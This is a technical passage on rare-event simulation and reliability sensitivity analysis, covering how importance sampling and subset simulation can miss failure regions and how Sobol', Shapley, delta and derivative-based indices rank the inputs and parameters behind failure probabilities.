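A system can often fail in more than one way, and all three methods can miss some of them. With importance sampling, the omission is hard to notice because the usual error estimate stays small. Suppose the system with one normal input also fails below −4.265, so that the true probability is 2 in 100,000. The sampler centred at 4.265 still gives about 1 in 100,000, with an estimated error of about 10%.

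The estimate is still unbiased. The sampler reaches the lower region about 7 times in 10¹⁸ draws, and each such draw would have a weight on the order of a trillion, just enough to make the long-run average correct. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) proves more generally that the draws cluster in the region the analyst knew about, so they look like accurate draws from a smaller failure event. The error depends on how much probability the missed regions hold. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) includes a test with four symmetric regions, in which the estimate from a sampler aimed at one region settled at a quarter of the true value with a small reported error.

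Beck and Zuev show the same effect in a model of fluid convection driven by random noise. Failure means that the simulated path leaves a bounded region, and the inputs that cause this form two roughly symmetric groups. They ran each sampler 100 times:

| Sampler | Average estimate | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 0.0034 | 17% |
| Centred on a random failure and its mirror image | 0.0032 | 132% |
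| Centred on the most probable failure found and its mirror image | 0.0034 | 8.3% |
| Centred on the most probable failure found only | 0.0018 | 5.5% |

The last sampler has the smallest spread, but its estimate is wrong by almost half. Repeating the analysis 100 times did not expose the error, because every repetition missed the same group of failures. A low coefficient of variation is therefore poor evidence that an importance sampling estimate is right, unless there is separate reason to think the sampler covers every failure region. Sampling from a distribution with heavier tails is a partial remedy. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) found that a heavier-tailed sampler was more likely to reach a third failure region that a light-tailed one had missed.

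In subset simulation, the Markov chains can get stuck in one region. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (Kanjilal and Bect, 2026) gives an example with two standard normal inputs, where the system fails if the first exceeds 4 or the second exceeds 5. The first condition accounts for 99% of the failure probability of 3.2 in 100,000. Near the origin, however, the safety margin shrinks much faster as the second input rises than as the first does. The samples closest to failure at the early levels therefore nearly all have a high second input, and the later levels explore only that direction. A run that finds only those failures gives a probability of about 3 in 10 million, a hundred times too low. Its failure samples also wrongly suggest that the second input causes the failures, when the first causes almost all of them.

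Kanjilal and Bect ran standard subset simulation 10,000 times on this example, with 500 samples per level. The average estimate was almost exactly right, but most estimates were far too low and a few were far too high, so a single run will probably give a value that is far too low. The root-mean-square error on a log₁₀ scale was 1.89, which corresponds to a factor of nearly 80.

Their directional version divides the input space into cones extending from the origin and gives each cone its own threshold. Samples in a direction where the margin shrinks slowly then no longer have to meet the same threshold as those in a direction where it shrinks fast. At the end, the method adds up the cones' failure probabilities. With two well-chosen cones, the typical error fell from 1.89 to 0.50, for 6% more model runs. When the division put the main failure region in the same cone as half of the minor one,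 the error was 1.88, almost the same as without cones.

Kanjilal and Bect also tested the system that fails when |U₁U₂| exceeds 12. Standard subset simulation did not reach all four failure regions, but it still estimated the probability well, because the regions are identical and the samples in one give the right conditional probabilities for all. The directional version with four cones found every region but was slightly less accurate, with an error of 0.32 against 0.29 at 1,000 samples per level. It had to estimate four thresholds from the same number of samples. For a sensitivity analysis, that loss of accuracy is probably worth accepting. The larger difficulty is choosing the cones when nobody knows how the system fails. Dividing the space by the sign of each input gives four cones for two inputs but over a million for twenty. They suggest creating the cones automatically during the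 run, but have not yet tried this.

Subset adaptive importance sampling combines the falling thresholds of subset simulation with several importance samplers. Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, start with samplers that are normal distributions centered at different points. In each round, the algorithm draws from all the samplers, moves the threshold closer to failure, assigns each promising sample to the sampler most likely to have produced it, and refits each sampler to the samples assigned to it. It calculates the weights using the average density of all the samplers, so a sample cannot receive a very large weight where any sampler has high density. If the effective sample size falls below half the number of samples, the algorithm flattens the weights before refitting.

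One test used a system with four failure regions and a failure probability of 6.4 in 100,000. The new method had a coefficient of variation of 4.7%, compared with 21.8% for an earlier combination of subset simulation and importance sampling, and 45% for another adaptive method. With four samplers, the new method found all four regions, while the other adaptive method found two. However, its accuracy depends heavily on the number of samplers. With 200 draws per sampler in each round, its relative error was 4.5% with four samplers but 34% with two. The user therefore needs some idea of how many failure regions there are, or must start with more samplers than seem necessary.

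Helal and Elvira also tested their method with up to 100 inputs, on a problem with a true probability of 2.33 in 10,000. With 80 inputs their estimate was 2.13 in 10,000, while the earlier combination gave less than 1 in 100 billion. The failure region in this problem has a single flat boundary, so the first-order method would solve it exactly. The test therefore does not show whether the new method can find several failure regions with 80 inputs. It also took a lot of computation, at more than 100,000 runs. Helal and Elvira compared their method with two others, but not with standard subset simulation with Markov chains, which works well with many inputs.

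### Surrogate models in the tail

If even a few thousand runs are too many, the analyst can fit a surrogate model to a few hundred and sample from the surrogate instead. Merritt and colleagues warn that ordinary surrogates typically fail to capture the tail of the output. One reason is that training runs rarely land near the failure boundary, so the surrogate has to extrapolate to it. Suppose the output is normally distributed and failure lies 4.75 standard deviations above the mean, which has a probability of about one in a million. With 500 training runs at randomly drawn inputs, there is only an 11% chance that any output is more than 3.5 standard deviations above the mean.

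Small surrogate errors near the failure boundary also have large effects. If the surrogate's output is off by 0.2 standard deviations, the estimated probability could be anything from 0.37 to 2.6 in a million. The same error at a threshold one standard deviation above the mean would change the probability by about a third at most. A surrogate can therefore have a very small average error and still give a poor estimate of the failure probability. *Efficient failure probability calculation through mesh refinement* (2015) cites a proof that sampling from the surrogate alone can give a wrong answer however small the surrogate's average error is.

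That work addresses this by using the surrogate for most samples and the true model for the doubtful ones. *Determination of Bond Wire Failure Probabilities in Microelectronic Packages* (2016) describes a simple version in which the analyst first classifies all the samples with the surrogate. The analyst then checks the batch closest to the failure boundary with the true model, corrects any misclassified samples, and moves to the next batch until the estimate stops changing.

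Adaptive surrogate methods choose training runs that improve accuracy near the failure boundary. Accuracy far from the boundary is unnecessary, since the estimate depends only on whether each sample fails. *Integration of local and global surrogates for failure probability estimation* (Gaymann, Cardenas and Jo, 2026) fits one surrogate to the whole input space and adds local ones in a zone around the estimated boundary. *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2026) uses an adaptive importance sampler to find where failures are likely, and refines the surrogate there.

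These methods greatly reduce the error near a known boundary, but they can still miss a failure region. If the early surrogate wrongly classifies part of the input space as safe, the algorithm may never run the true model there. It is safer to use the surrogate only to choose the sampling density q, and to run the true model to check whether each draw fails. A poor surrogate then makes the weights less stable, but the estimate remains unbiased as long as q gives positive density to every possible failure. Analysts can also fit a surrogate to the failure probability as a function of the distribution parameters. This function is much smoother than the failure indicator.

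## Ranking the varying inputs that lead to failure

Once the analyst has some simulated failures, the Sobol' indices of the failure indicator show which varying inputs lead to them. The distribution parameters stay fixed at their assumed values throughout. As before, the first-order index Sᵢ is Var(P(failure | Xᵢ)) / (p(1 − p)). The total-effect index is

Tᵢ = 1 − Var(P(failure | X₋ᵢ)) / (p(1 − p)).

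If the inputs are independent, both indices can be interpreted by redrawing some inputs of a system that has failed. If q is the probability that the system fails again when Xᵢ is kept and all the other inputs are redrawn, then Sᵢ = (q − p)/(1 − p). When p is small, Sᵢ is almost equal to q, and the total effect Tᵢ is almost equal to the probability that the failure goes away when only Xᵢ is redrawn.

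In the earlier beam example, p = 0.0027. A failed beam given a new load but the same strength fails again about 40% of the time, while one given a new strength but the same load fails again less than 1% of the time. The first-order indices are 0.40 for strength and 0.006 for load. Redrawing only the load removes 60% of the failures, so the load's total effect is 0.60, compared with 0.99 for strength. The load hardly ever causes a failure by itself, but most failures of weak beams also needed a fairly high load.

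### Reusing the failure samples

Redrawing inputs and running the model again is expensive when failures are rare. Bayes' rule makes the new runs unnecessary. Write fᵢ(x) for the original density of an input and fᵢ(x | F) for its density among failures. Then

P(failure | Xᵢ = x) = p rᵢ(x), where rᵢ(x) = fᵢ(x | F) / fᵢ(x).

A strength of 22 is 115 times as common among failed beams as among all beams, so a beam of that strength is 115 times as likely to fail as an average one. For a load of 25 the ratio is only 2.3. The ratio averages 1 over the original distribution. Averaging its square over that distribution is the same as averaging the ratio itself over failures, so

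Sᵢ = (p / (1 − p)) Var(rᵢ) = (p / (1 − p)) (E[rᵢ | failure] − 1).

The analyst already knows the original density and has an estimate of p. The only other thing needed is the input's density among failures, and the same failure samples provide that for every input. Defaux and Perrin (2018), in *Efficient evaluation of reliability-oriented sensitivity indices*, used this approach to find the inputs whose variability an engineer should reduce first. The calculation has four steps:

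1. Estimate p with any method that also produces failure samples, and keep the samples.
2. Use half of the samples to estimate the density of Xᵢ among failures, for example by placing a small bell curve on each value and adding the curves up (a kernel density estimate).
3. Calculate rᵢ at each of the remaining samples and take the average.
4. Subtract 1 and multiply by p/(1 − p).

Splitting the samples avoids the bias that comes from testing a density on the points used to fit it.

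The saving in model runs can be large. In *Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples*, Ehre, Papaioannou and Straub (2023) tested a function of three correlated inputs with a failure probability of 0.0053. An adaptive importance sampler using 40,000 model runs gave first-order indices with coefficients of variation of 2% to 3%. Two methods that redraw inputs took 2.5 million and 7.5 million runs and gave coefficients of variation of 9% to 70%.

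Estimating the density also introduces errors. Failures lie where the original density is small, so the ratio divides by a small number and magnifies them. Derennes, Morio and Simatos (2019), in *Simultaneous estimation of complementary moment independent and reliability-oriented sensitivity measures*, analyzed a mechanical oscillator 100 times. The largest first-order index averaged 0.014, with a standard deviation of 0.043. A standard rule for choosing the width of the bell curves also works badly when failures form several clusters.

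Total effects are harder to estimate because they need the joint density of all inputs except one. Even in a column model with four inputs, Ehre and colleagues found significant errors in the three-dimensional densities, and the coefficients of variation for some total effects were as high as 35%. They recommend the method for first-order indices with any number of inputs, but for total effects only when there are few inputs.

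### Direction factors and the effect of rarity

When the first-order reliability method is accurate, the analyst can get both indices without failure samples. The calculation needs only the distance β to the design point and the direction factors αᵢ, whose squares are the importance factors described earlier. Papaioannou and Straub proved that, for a flat failure boundary and independent inputs, Sᵢ = C(αᵢ²) and Tᵢ = 1 − C(1 − αᵢ²), where

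C(a) = (1 / (p(1 − p))) ∫₀ᵃ exp(−β² / (1 + r)) / (2π√(1 − r²)) dr.

The proof uses the redrawing idea. Two systems that share only input i have safety margins with correlation αᵢ², and the integral is the probability that both fail minus p². C increases with a, so αᵢ², Sᵢ and Tᵢ rank the inputs in the same order.

But their values differ greatly. If p is 1 in 100,000 and one input has a squared factor of 0.9, its first-order index is about 0.3 and its total effect is nearly 1. A second input with the remaining 0.1 has a first-order index of about 0.00005 and a total effect of 0.70.

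Rare failures tend to cross the failure boundary only slightly, which is why main effects turn into interactions. In this example, the boundary is 4.26 standard deviations from the mean, and the average failure goes only 0.21 beyond it. The minor input contributes 0.45 on average to the total distance from the mean. Redrawing that input usually removes its contribution, and the system no longer fails. So even an input that dominates the safety margin can seldom cause a failure on its own.

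*Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss, 2021) shows the same effect for the sum of three independent standard normal inputs. By the formula above, if the sum exceeds the threshold half the time, the inputs' individual effects together explain 65% of the indicator's variance and the three-way interaction explains about a quarter. At a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, the individual effects explain 0.5% and the three-way interaction 87%, although the model is still a plain sum.

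Papaioannou and Straub checked their formula on a steel column with a failure probability of 8.35 in 100,000. These are the indices from direct sampling, next to the squared direction factors:

| Input | Squared direction factor | First-order index | Total-effect index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow load | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Initial bend in the column | 0.18 | 0.004 | 0.74 |
| Yield strength | 0.04 | 0.0005 | 0.36 |
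| Permanent load | 0.015 | 0.0002 | 0.24 |
| Stiffness | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.21 |

The formula reproduced the total effects to within 2%. Direct sampling took 70 million runs for each repetition. The formula was less accurate on a truss for which the first-order method gave a failure probability of 0.028 instead of 0.043, but it still ranked the inputs correctly. Papaioannou and Straub advise against using the formula for strongly nonlinear problems.

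An engineer may be able to treat some of the five inputs as constant, even though the lowest total effect in the table, for stiffness, is 0.21. For a small direction factor, the total effect is roughly |αᵢ|β/√π, so it falls in proportion to the factor and not to its square. At a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, redrawing an input with a squared factor of 0.01 changes which systems fail much more than it changes how many fail. The input's total effect is 0.25, but fixing it at its mean lowers p by only about 9%.

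A total effect near zero is therefore good evidence that an input can be fixed, but an input with a large total effect may be fixable too. Papaioannou and Straub accept direction factors for this kind of screening if the cut-off depends on β. At a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, a direction factor of 0.01 gives a total effect of 0.025. They also mention the omission sensitivity factor, which is closer to what the engineer wants to know because it measures how much β changes when a constant replaces the input.

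### Dependent inputs

Suppose wet weather both weakens the beam and adds to its load, so that strength and load have a correlation of −0.5. The failure probability then rises to 0.0082. Because the inputs are correlated, as in the first section, the first-order index of strength now includes some of the load's influence.

Ehre and colleagues separate the two by transforming the failure samples they already have:

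1. Put the inputs in some order and convert the first to a standard normal variable on its own.
2. Convert each later input using its distribution given the inputs before it. The new variables are independent of one another.
3. Calculate the indices of the new variables. The first keeps the full effect of its input, including any influence through correlated inputs. The last keeps only the independent effect, which is what remains once the others are known.
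4. Move the first input to the end of the order and repeat until each input has been first once and last once.

With d inputs this takes d transformations and no new model runs. For the correlated beam the first-order indices are:

| Input | Full | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Load | 0.12 | 0.006 |

Ehre and colleagues applied the method to the foundation of an offshore wind turbine. The wind load follows a distribution whose two parameters are uncertain. The load had a full index of about 0.75 and an independent index of about 0.25, so about two-thirds of its influence came through its dependence on those parameters. The parameters had small full indices, and their independent indices were zero because they affect the foundation only through the load. An engineer who saw only the full index might overestimate how much could be learned from the load's own randomness.

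The second step needs conditional distributions for every order, and these can be very laborious to work out with more than three dependent inputs. They are easy to calculate if the analyst assumes Gaussian dependence, which pairwise correlations describe completely. But that assumption can be wrong in the tails, where failures happen.

### Shapley effects

A ranking with two or four numbers per input can be hard to use. Shapley effects, the averages over orders mentioned earlier, give only one number per input. Let C(u) be the share of the indicator's variance explained by a group of inputs u, so C is 0 for no inputs and 1 for all of them. An input's credit in a given order is the increase in C when it is added to the inputs before it.

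For the original beam, strength's share is 0.40 when it comes first and 0.99 when it comes second, for an average of 0.70. The load's average share is the remaining 0.30. Il Idrissi and colleagues call these averages target Shapley effects when the output is the failure indicator. They proved that the effects are never negative, even when the inputs are dependent. When the inputs are independent, the effects divide each interaction equally among the inputs involved. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) describes how the effects also divide contributions that come from correlation.

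Calculating the effects exactly takes a lot of computation, because 10 inputs have 3.6 million possible orders. Analysts usually average over a random selection of orders, but they still need C for many groups of inputs. Demange-Chryst, Bachoc and Morio (2022) estimated C from the draws of an earlier importance sampling analysis, without running the model again, in *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*. Their method approximates conditional distributions using each draw's nearest neighbours, which works poorly with more than about 10 inputs because even the nearest draws are far apart.

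Monteiro and colleagues replace the neighbours with densities. The formula for Sᵢ also holds for groups of inputs, including dependent ones:

C(u) = (p / (1 − p)) (E[f(x_u | F) / f(x_u) | failure] − 1).

The method fits a density, often a mixture of five normal distributions, to each group's failure samples. Using M random orders of the d inputs requires at most M(d − 1) values of C.

They also estimate the error from the same samples by shuffling them, repeating the fits and recording the range r of the credits that an input receives. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded variables is likely to differ from its expected value, then gives a 95% margin of about 1.36 r/√M, where M is the number of orders. With 100 orders and a range of 0.5, the margin is 0.07, about twice the average effect of an input when there are 30 inputs. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about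 4,600 orders.

The margin describes how far an estimate may be from the method's average estimate, not from the true value. If the fitted density is biased, the whole interval can be shifted away from the true value.

Monteiro and colleagues' first test used a linear model with 30 correlated inputs and a failure probability of about 1 in 1,000. Estimates of C stabilized with about 5,000 to 6,000 failure samples. The normal mixture was the most accurate of three density estimators and took 1 hour 26 minutes for 100 orders. Kernel estimates were faster but had very wide margins of error. Normalizing flows, which are neural networks that learn a density, took 26 hours and estimated the largest effects poorly.

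The second test was a model of forest fires with 10 inputs, in which wind speed and the moisture of dead fuel had a correlation of −0.8. The three estimators agreed with one another but did not reach the reference values from a much larger simulation. Monteiro and colleagues suggest that the estimators share an error or that the 200 orders were a poor selection. Either way, agreement between density estimators is weak evidence that the results are right.

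They also calculated the effects at each threshold of an adaptive importance sampler, for a function of 20 inputs. One input with a simple linear term had a major influence at the early thresholds and none at the last. Two inputs that enter the function as a product gained influence together. An analyst who ranks inputs at an easier threshold to save runs may therefore get the wrong ranking for the real failure.

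One known fault of Shapley effects is that they can give credit to an input that the model never uses. Suppose a system fails when one normally distributed input exceeds its 99.9th percentile, and a second, unused input has a correlation of 0.9 with the first. The unused input gets an effect of 0.14 because it predicts failure when it is considered before the first input. That credit is reasonable for finding warning signs but misleading for preventing failures, since changing the unused input would achieve nothing. Monteiro and colleagues note that this fault has led to new indices, including proportional marginal effects.

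The effects also can't separate interaction from dependence. The load's effect is similar for the original beam (0.30) and the correlated one (0.27), even though it comes almost entirely from interaction in the first case and partly from correlation in the second.

With a flat boundary and independent inputs, Shapley effects also become more equal as p gets smaller, because C approaches zero for every group that leaves out a relevant input. Almost all the credit in each ordering then goes to the relevant input that comes last, and averaging over the orderings gives each relevant input a nearly equal share. At a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, two inputs with squared direction factors of 0.9 and 0.1 already have Shapley effects of 0.65 and 0.35. Similar Shapley effects for a very rare failure may therefore be poor evidence that the inputs contribute equally to the safety margin.

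### Whether failure occurs and what happens within it

The indices so far describe how inputs influence whether the system fails. Raguet and Marrel (2018) call this target sensitivity analysis in *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures*. An analyst may also want to know which inputs determine how severe a failure is, which the paper calls conditional sensitivity analysis. For a dyke, the river's flow might largely determine whether water comes over the top, while another input determines how far the flood then rises.

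Derennes and colleagues give an example in which the two rankings are opposite. The output is X₁ when X₁ is at most 3, and X₁ + |X₂| when X₁ is greater than 3. The system fails when the output exceeds 3. The inputs X₁ and X₂ are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variances of 1 and 5, respectively. X₁ alone determines whether the system fails, but once it has failed, most of the variation in the output comes from X₂.

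They measure both kinds of influence with Borgonovo's delta, an index that researchers have also applied to AI-enabled cyber risk. It compares the whole distribution of the output before and after someone learns an input:

δᵢ = ½ E[ ∫ |f_Y(y) − f_{Y|Xᵢ}(y)| dy ].

The integral is twice the area by which the two densities fail to overlap. Delta is 0 if the input and output are independent, and it never exceeds 1. For conditional analysis, the same formula applies with every distribution restricted to failures. For target analysis, the output is the failure indicator, and Derennes and colleagues rescale the index to

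η̄ᵢ = ½ ∫ |fᵢ(x | F) − fᵢ(x)| dx,

which again compares an input's density among failures with its original density. In their example, the target index is 0.9987 for X₁ and 0 for X₂, while the conditional index is 0.08 for X₁ and 0.77 for X₂.

One set of failure samples is enough to estimate both indices if the analyst keeps the output of each failed run. Samples from Markov chains, however, may not be independent enough to give accurate estimates. This happened in a test with the output X₁ + X₂², where the estimates of the conditional index of X₁ averaged 0.072 but the true value was 0.001. Increasing the final stage of the chain from 3 steps to 30 lowered the average to 0.021.

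The target index can be easier to read than a first-order Sobol' index when failure is rare. For the beam, the target index was 0.96 for strength and 0.45 for load, compared with first-order indices of 0.40 and 0.006. In the oscillator model, where the failure probability was about 9 in 100,000, every first-order index averaged 0.014 or less. The three leading inputs had target indices of 0.91, 0.83 and 0.65, and both indices ranked them in the same order. Target indices are not shares of a total and don't add up to 1.

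Ranking inputs by their effect on the output as a whole can be misleading about which ones matter for failure. Derennes and colleagues modelled where a rocket stage lands in the ocean and defined failure as a landing more than 15 kilometres from the predicted point. The error in the rocket's compass direction had the largest delta for the miss distance across all landings, but it ranked last of the six inputs for both the occurrence of failure and the miss distance among failures.

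### When dependence measures do better than variance

Kernel dependence measures also look at whole distributions, but they don't require the analyst to estimate densities. A kernel k(x, x′) is a score for how similar two values are. A common choice is exp(−(x − x′)²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical values and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With a second kernel l for the output, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion is

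H = E[k(X, X′) l(Y, Y′)] + E[k(X, X′)] E[l(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, X′) l(Y, Y″)],

where (X′, Y′) and (X″, Y″) are independent copies of (X, Y). H is large when pairs of runs with similar inputs also tend to have similar outputs. With suitable kernels, it is zero only if input and output are independent. The analyst can estimate it by averaging over pairs of existing runs.

Raguet and Marrel list several weaknesses of variance-based indices. The indices take many runs to estimate accurately, the variance may be a poor summary of how the output varies, and a first-order index can be zero for an input that matters. The last problem occurred in the earlier example Y = X₁X₂, where learning X₁ changes the spread of Y but not its mean. Delta and H are both positive in that example. Kernels can also handle inputs that are categories, such as soil type, and outputs that consist of several numbers.

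That last weakness disappears when the output is the failure indicator. The indicator is either 0 or 1, so its mean determines its whole distribution, and a first-order index of zero means that the input and the indicator are independent. Delta and kernel measures are therefore most useful for conditional analysis, especially if a few extreme failures dominate the variance of the output. For target analysis, their main advantage is that they may be easier to estimate from few runs.

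Kernel measures are less reliable for ranking inputs than for detecting whether an input matters. The value of H depends on the kernel's width and the input's scale, so Raguet and Marrel suggest replacing each input's values with their ranks before comparing inputs. They also warn that low failure probabilities make estimation difficult for every target method. If l is 1 when two runs have the same outcome and 0 otherwise, H equals 2p²(1 − p)² times a squared distance between the input's distribution among failures and its distribution among non-failures. For the beam, that factor is about 0.000014, so the analyst needs to rescale H before interpreting its size.

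Neither delta nor H detects an input that affects failure only in combination with another. Suppose a system has two independent switches, each equally likely to be on or off, and fails when both are in the same position. Each switch then scores zero on both measures, as it does on the first-order index. The analyst would have to test the two switches as a group, or calculate their total effects, which are both 1.

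## Ranking the unknown parameters behind the distributions

The rankings of varying inputs hold every distribution parameter at its assumed value. To find out why the estimate might be wrong, an analyst has to vary those parameters and see how this affects the conditional failure probability p(θ). The effect is often large, because a small change in the centre or spread of a distribution can greatly change the probability in its tail.

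### How the tail magnifies lack of knowledge

A standard normal variable exceeds 4.265 with probability 1 in 100,000. If its mean is 0.5 instead of 0, the probability is 8.3 in 100,000, and if its mean is −0.5, the probability is 0.09 in 100,000. If these two means are equally likely, the average probability is 4.2 in 100,000. Not knowing the mean raises the average probability because the higher mean adds much more than the lower mean takes away.

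If the mean is itself normal, centred on 0 with standard deviation s, the variable has a total variance of 1 + s², and the average failure probability is Φ(−4.265/√(1 + s²)). The second column below gives the number of measurements that would leave this much uncertainty about the mean. For comparison, the last column gives the probability of exceeding a threshold of 1.

| s | Measurements | Average probability of exceeding 4.265 | Average probability of exceeding 1 |
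|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unlimited | 1.0 in 100,000 | 0.159 |
| 0.3 | 11 | 2.2 in 100,000 | 0.169 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6.8 in 100,000 | 0.186 |
| 1 | 1 | 128 in 100,000 | 0.240 |

With four measurements, the average is only 17% too high for the ordinary event but almost seven times too high for the rare one. Reducing the excess for the rare event to 10% takes about 100 measurements.

Raising the mean by a small amount ε multiplies p by about exp(hε), where h = φ(t)/Φ(−t) is the slope of ln p with respect to the mean, t is the threshold and φ is the standard normal density. This slope is 1.5 at a threshold of 1 and 4.5 at 4.265. Errors in the standard deviation matter even more because their effect grows roughly with the square of the threshold. A standard deviation that is 1% too small lowers p by about 1.5% at a threshold of 1, but by about 17% at 4.265.

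As mentioned earlier, Merritt and colleagues expect relative uncertainty to grow as failure gets rarer, partly because the squared coefficient of variation of p(θ) is at most (1 − m)/m, where m is the mean of p(θ). This upper bound rises as failure gets rarer, but the actual uncertainty need not. For example, if the tail follows a power law, P(X > t) = (c/t)ᵃ, a 10% error in the scale c changes the failure probability by the same factor at every threshold. Only an error in the exponent a has a larger relative effect at higher thresholds.

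### Derivatives from existing runs

The cheapest way to rank distribution parameters is to calculate the derivative of p with respect to each one, and the failure samples from an earlier analysis are enough for this. The failure probability is the integral of the input density f(x; θ) over the failure region. That region doesn't move when θ changes, so only the density needs differentiating:

∂p/∂θ = E[Z ∂ln f(X; θ)/∂θ] = p × (average of ∂ln f/∂θ over the failure samples).

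The score function is ∂ln f/∂θ. For the mean of a normal input, it equals the input minus its mean, divided by its variance. In the running example, the failed beams have an average strength of 21.4, which is 28.6 below the mean, and the variance is 100. Their average score is therefore −0.286. Multiplying this by p = 0.0027 gives the derivative quoted earlier, −0.00077, with no new model runs.

Failure samples are close to ideal for this purpose. *Optimal Importance Sampling Densities for Estimating Several Expectations at Once* (Beh and Morio, 2026) derives the best sampling density for estimating a probability and its derivative together. Its test system has two standard normal inputs and fails when the first exceeds a threshold that rises with the square of the second. Using perfect failure samples took 20% to 60% more runs than sampling from the best density. Sampling to suit the derivative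 alone was much worse, because it gave the probability estimate infinite variance.

The derivative in that example is negative because failure requires the second input to be near zero, so widening its distribution makes failure less likely. With the threshold starting at 3 and the middle of the three curvatures tested, a 1% increase in the standard deviation lowers p by 0.8%. An analyst who widens every distribution to be conservative may therefore lower the estimate of p.

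Raw derivatives depend on units, so analysts often compare the percentage change in p per 1% change in each parameter. For the beam, these are −14% for the mean strength, 7% for the standard deviation of strength, 6% for the mean load and 1% for the standard deviation of the load. This ranking is useful for design, but a better local measure for choosing which parameter to study is the derivative of ln p multiplied by the parameter's standard error. If the mean strength has a standard error of 0.2 after 2,500 tests and the mean load has a standard error of 2 after four load records, the resulting uncertainties in ln p are 0.06 and 0.57, so the mean load contributes about ten times as much uncertainty as the mean strength.

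The score function cannot handle a parameter inside the model, such as the stiffness of a column, because changing it moves the failure region. The analyst can instead estimate the sensitivity by rerunning the simulation with a slightly different stiffness and comparing the two estimates of p, but only runs that switch between safe and failed contribute to the difference. A smaller change in stiffness reduces the approximation error but also makes fewer runs switch, so the sensitivity estimate becomes noisier.

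Au and Cao (2025), in *Reliability Sensitivity with Response Gradient*, avoid this by differentiating the output of each run. Write α for the parameter, Y for the output and f_Y for the density of Y. They proved that

∂p/∂α = f_Y(t) × E[∂Y/∂α | Y = t].

The density measures how concentrated the runs are at the failure threshold t, and the average gradient measures how fast they cross it as α changes. No run lands exactly on the threshold, so Au and Cao average over nearby runs, giving closer runs more weight. The weighting window must be wide enough to include sufficient runs, but widening it adds bias. Subset simulation produces enough runs near the threshold, and a single analysis gives both p and its derivatives at every threshold it passes. Each run of the model must also return the gradient.

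Au and Cao tested the method with 1,000 samples at each of three levels and repeated each analysis 1,000 times. When the output was normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the failure probability p was about 0.001, raising the mean by 1% raised p by about 3%, and raising the standard deviation by 1% raised it by about 10%. The raw derivatives of p shrink towards zero in the tail only because the density does, so Au and Cao recommend dividing them by p before comparing parameters or thresholds.

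The estimates for some parameters were very noisy. In a five-storey building that buckles at its weakest storey, the stiffness of the second storey has no effect in 80% of runs, because another storey is the weakest, so the estimate depends on the other 20%. In a vibrating structure with 400 random inputs, the estimates for the natural frequency scattered about ten times as widely as those for the damping, and Au and Cao don't fully understand why.

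Special structure in a system can greatly reduce the number of model runs needed to compute derivatives. *Surface decomposition method for sensitivity analysis of first-passage dynamic reliability* (2025) uses the linearity of certain vibrating systems. In its first example, the method took 714 model runs to compute the derivatives for two parameters. Finite differences with importance sampling took 136,000 runs for one parameter and 347,000 for the other.

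### Importance measures in fault trees

A fault tree expresses the system's failure probability as a formula in the failure probabilities of its parts, so its derivatives are easy to calculate. For example, suppose a cooling system fails if a valve sticks or if two redundant pumps both fail. The valve sticks with probability 0.0001, each pump fails with probability 0.02, and the three failures are independent. The system's failure probability is then very nearly 0.0001 + 0.02² = 0.0005.

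The Birnbaum importance of a part is the probability that the system fails if the part has failed, minus the probability that the system fails if the part works. This equals the derivative of the system's failure probability with respect to the part's. The Fussell–Vesely importance is the fraction by which the system's failure probability would fall if the part never failed.

| Part | Failure probability | Birnbaum | Fussell–Vesely |
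|---|---|---|---|
| Valve | 0.0001 | 0.9996 | 0.20 |
| Each pump | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.80 |

Birnbaum importance ranks the valve above the pumps because the system always fails if the valve sticks, whereas a failed pump still leaves the other one. Fussell–Vesely importance ranks the pumps higher because the valve hardly ever sticks, so most system failures involve the pumps. Birnbaum importance helps an operator decide which part must never be out of service, and Fussell–Vesely importance helps an engineer decide which part to improve. Here Fussell–Vesely importance is also the percentage change in the system's failure probability per 1% change in the part's. The three Fussell–Vesely values add up to 1.8 because joint pump failures are counted in full for each pump.

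Neither measure reflects how uncertain the failure probabilities are. Suppose long records fix each pump's probability to within 10%, while the valve's could be anything from 0.00001 to 0.001. Varying one pump's probability over its range changes the system's failure probability only from 0.00046 to 0.00054, but varying the valve's changes it from 0.0004 to 0.0014. The valve is the part to study, although it has the lowest Fussell–Vesely importance.

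Multiplying each derivative by the size of the parameter's uncertainty would correct this ranking, but it doesn't help when the derivative is unrepresentative. Suppose a system fails if a normal variable with standard deviation 1 is either above 4.265 or below −4.265. At a mean of 0, the failure probability is 2 in 100,000. Its derivative with respect to the mean is zero, because raising the mean increases one tail as fast as it reduces the other, so any measure based on this derivative gives the mean an importance of zero. Yet if the mean is uncertain with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average failure probability is 13.6 in 100,000, nearly seven times as high.

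### The two-level method

A global analysis finds such effects by trying parameter values across their whole range. It has an outer loop over the parameters and an inner loop over the varying inputs:

1. Draw a set of values for the unknown parameters θ from the distributions that describe what is known about them.
2. Holding those values fixed, estimate p(θ) with a rare-event method.
3. Repeat for many draws, and fit a surrogate model to the resulting pairs of θ and p(θ).
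4. Calculate the Sobol' indices of the surrogate.

Merritt and colleagues report a general consensus that a plain double loop is infeasible for all but the simplest problems, and argue that subset simulation in the inner loop and a polynomial surrogate outside it make the method practical. The surrogate is a polynomial chaos expansion, a sum of polynomials that are uncorrelated with one another under the distribution of θ:

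p(θ) ≈ β₀ + β₁Ψ₁(θ) + β₂Ψ₂(θ) + …

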